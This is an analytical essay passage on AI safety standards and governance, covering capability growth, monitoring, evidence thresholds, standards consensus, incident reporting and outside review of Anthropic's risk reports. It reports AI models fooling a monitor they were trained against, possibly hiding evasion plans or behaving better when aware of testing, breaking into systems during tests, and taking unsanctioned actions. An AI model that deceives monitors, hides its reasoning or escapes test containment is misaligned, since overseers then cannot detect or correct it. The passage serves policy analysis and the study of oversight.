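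### The speed of AI and the speed of standards

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

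Standards take much longer. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, which led to a 16-month postponement of most of the high-risk duties. At METR's rate, time horizons would grow about 22-fold in those 16 months. An international standard typically takes about three years, and at the same rate time horizons would grow about a thousandfold in that time.

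A three-year extrapolation should not be taken literally, and METR's tasks mostly involve software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between these tasks and ones that are easier to check. When they had agents write AI research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

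Some standards also need updating more often than others. A set of capability tests is useless once every new model passes them all. The inclining test has measured ships' stability for more than a century because it does not depend on the ship's design. A goal-based standard, such as requiring developers to show that an agent cannot reach the internet during a test, could last much longer than a list of approved security products. Developers would still have to show this again for each new model, because a more capable agent may find a way out that an older one missed.

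### Fixes that hide the cause

A developer who finds a model cheating can train it to stop by using a second AI system, called a monitor, to flag the cheating. But METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a small model that learned to fool a monitor about 25 times its size when researchers trained it directly against that monitor.

A developer may be unable to tell whether a model has stopped cheating or learned to hide it. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its runs and the monitor catches 80% of the cheating, so the developer sees it in 8% of runs. After training, the developer sees it in 0.8%. The model may now cheat in only 1% of runs while the monitor still catches 80% of the cheating, or it may still cheat in 10% of runs while the monitor catches only 8% of it.

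This is overfitting in the statistical sense, because the training has fitted the model to one monitor. Statisticians check for overfitting by testing a model on data they did not use to fit it, and developers can do the same with a second monitor that they never use in training.

A real dispute of this kind followed the AISI incident. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training could explain the improvement, or the newer models may have been aware of being tested. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk assessment that this awareness may be more common than it believes.

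The first description of an incident can also point to too narrow a fix. According to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress in a letter that break-ins by its models were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from that letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. A correct configuration would have prevented the break-ins, but it would not change what the models do when they reach a real system.

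METR found that monitors with access to a model's reasoning are highly effective when the task is hard enough to require reasoning, largely because the model nearly always writes down its plan to evade the monitor. A standard that required developers to penalize suspicious reasoning might therefore create a new hazard, since models could learn to leave the plan out.

### How much evidence to wait for

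Some researchers and politicians want stronger evidence before governments restrict AI. In 2025 Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues argued in Science that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help to produce it. In a 2024 article, which Casper and colleagues quote, Bommasani and 16 others wrote that before governments adopt "highly committal policy", the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing California's SB 1047, saying that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Tris and the Eastland's boats support this view, because in both cases a remedy that nobody had tested did harm.

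Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of evidence "can lead to systematic neglect of certain risks", because the available evidence is biased. Some harms are hard to measure. Developers can easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but it may still favour or disfavour the group in subtler ways. Companies also choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on why.

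Casper and colleagues also compare recent calls for evidence with the tobacco industry's. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues add that five of the 2024 article's 17 writers had industry ties that it did not list. The article now carries a note that some affiliations are unlisted. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

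They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document and report. Bommasani and colleagues also want policy to generate evidence, so the two sides disagree mainly about how governments should handle expensive restrictions while that evidence is being gathered.

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for better evidence, a sudden advance in AI may leave them unprepared.

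The dilemma can be less severe for inexpensive rules. Suppose a restriction would cost $1 billion a year and prevent a $100 billion disaster, and experts put the yearly chance of that disaster anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. The restriction would save between $0.1 billion and $5 billion a year on average, so these estimates don't show whether it is worth the cost. A reporting rule that costs $10 million a year would be worth it if it had even a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of preventing the disaster.

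Anticipatory rules can fixate too, on harms people have only imagined. American nuclear regulators concentrated on a break in a reactor's largest pipe, which has never happened. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor object to both hopeful and fearful visions of AI as something like a separate species. They argue that drastic measures against an imagined superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary, if powerful, technology. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, calls science-fiction scenarios "primarily a vessel for fear" that don't point to realistic policies. But one scenario he criticises has rogue AIs escape from their containers and design a deadly virus. He concedes that the escapes are already happening, so people did foresee part of the danger.

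Kapoor and colleagues favour institutional reform and "a broad portfolio of defenses" over planning for any single scenario. They write that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central". Hugging Face's own defences, for example, stopped the intrusion and would have been just as useful against human hackers. But resilience takes time to build, and Kapoor and colleagues expect organisations to change more slowly than AI. Resilience also may not help against a harm too large to recover from.

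### Why committees agree on failures they have seen

Standards bodies work by consensus. The international definition requires general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group, though not unanimity. A committee of national experts revises a draft until it settles the main objections, and then countries vote. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a draft needs two-thirds of the participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against, so if 30 countries vote, eight can block it.

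This procedure favours failures that have already happened. Everyone accepts that they are possible, engineers can reproduce them in a laboratory, and somebody usually sells a remedy. A failure that nobody has seen leaves much more room for disagreement.

Suppose ten members each vote for a precaution only if they think the yearly chance of the failure is above 1%. For a failure they have all seen, their estimates range from 2% to 4% and average 3%, so all ten vote yes. For a failure nobody has seen, seven members estimate 10% and three estimate 0.1%. The average is about 7%, more than twice as high, but the three no votes are enough to block the precaution.

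Consensus helps because companies are more likely to follow a standard their engineers helped to write, and because objections can remove bad ideas. A committee can also avoid arguing about particular failures by setting standards for management. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to identify and manage the risks of its own AI systems. But this work can become a paperwork exercise, as the Nimrod's safety case did.

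Cotra thinks it is too early even to discuss standards for loss of control over AI. In her view, companies and outside scientists lack the "basic prerequisites", such as a shared understanding of the current risk and of how well each company's precautions work. Companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She therefore wants outside investigators to focus on producing evidence and to publish as much of it as they can, so that rival companies can copy what works and scientists can judge for themselves.

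### Collecting near misses

Near misses would give standards committees more than one event to learn from. Several public databases already collect AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the OECD. Both rely heavily on news reports, so they mostly contain failures that journalists noticed. They are useful for tracking public harms such as deepfakes, but much less so for studying near misses inside companies.

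Legal reporting duties such as those in California's SB 53 reach further, and New York's RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report, compared with California's 15 days. But a company can report only what it has found. Anthropic at first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts in which it believed Claude might have had internet access, and found three break-ins. It missed another set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. That set came to light in August only because staff were assembling material to share with METR. Reporting laws should therefore also require companies to search for incidents.

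Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. AI developers have an advantage over airlines because they can keep a complete written record of what an agent did, but they have to rely on AI to review 9.2 million transcripts.

Aviation's programmes had three things that AI lacks, the first of which is a stable technology. Airlines fly the same types of aircraft for decades, so a near miss from five years ago is still informative. Anthropic's account of the January break-in appeared in September, and AI time horizons had grown about fourfold by then at METR's rate.

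AI also lacks a shared measure of exposure. Analysts can compare airports by close encounters per flight, but they have not agreed on an equivalent of flights for AI agents, and the choice of unit greatly affects the resulting rate.

| Search or test | Found | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first scan | 3 incidents | 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic, wider scan | 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
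| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | 9 runs with unsanctioned actions | 43 runs | about 1 in 5 |

These rates are all correct, but they can't be compared directly. Most transcripts in the wider scan came from work in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible, while AISI had given the model a hacking task and an open connection. To tell whether agents were becoming safer, an analyst would need to count hours of work, or attempts with internet access, in the same way at every company. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) takes a step towards a common scale of severity by charting incidents by how far the agent knowingly overstepped its limits and how deceptive it was.

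The third thing is protected reporting, like NASA's scheme for pilots. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of California's public records but does not protect a company from penalties, and the state is already suing OpenAI over its failures. Anonymity would also be harder for AI companies. Removing the names from a pilot's report can hide who sent it because thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a few technical details might identify the source.

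A confidential scheme could still work if it were open to individual engineers and run by an agency with no power to punish. Cotra notes that people have tried private sharing between companies and found it very difficult. Outside testers may be a better source. AISI published the Mythos 5 incident even though its own decision to allow internet access had contributed to it.

### How hard it is to check from outside

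Companies could also let outsiders check their safety claims. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this judgment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing.

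METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to safeguards or training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The models' limited capabilities will stop being reassuring as the models improve, and METR's figures suggest that this could happen quickly.

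METR had similar reservations about how Anthropic assessed another danger, AI that automates research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the February 2026 edition did not adequately support the claim that the risk was very low. In its review of the August edition, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

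METR had much more access for that second review but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, since helping competitors move faster could itself be dangerous, but the redactions leave other scientists unable to judge whether METR read the evidence correctly. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

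Redaction was much less of a problem in a pilot study earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, with all four companies taking part. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it marked, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Companies can apparently share evidence about how their agents misbehave more easily than evidence about how much AI is speeding up their research. A standard for self-improving AI would need the latter.
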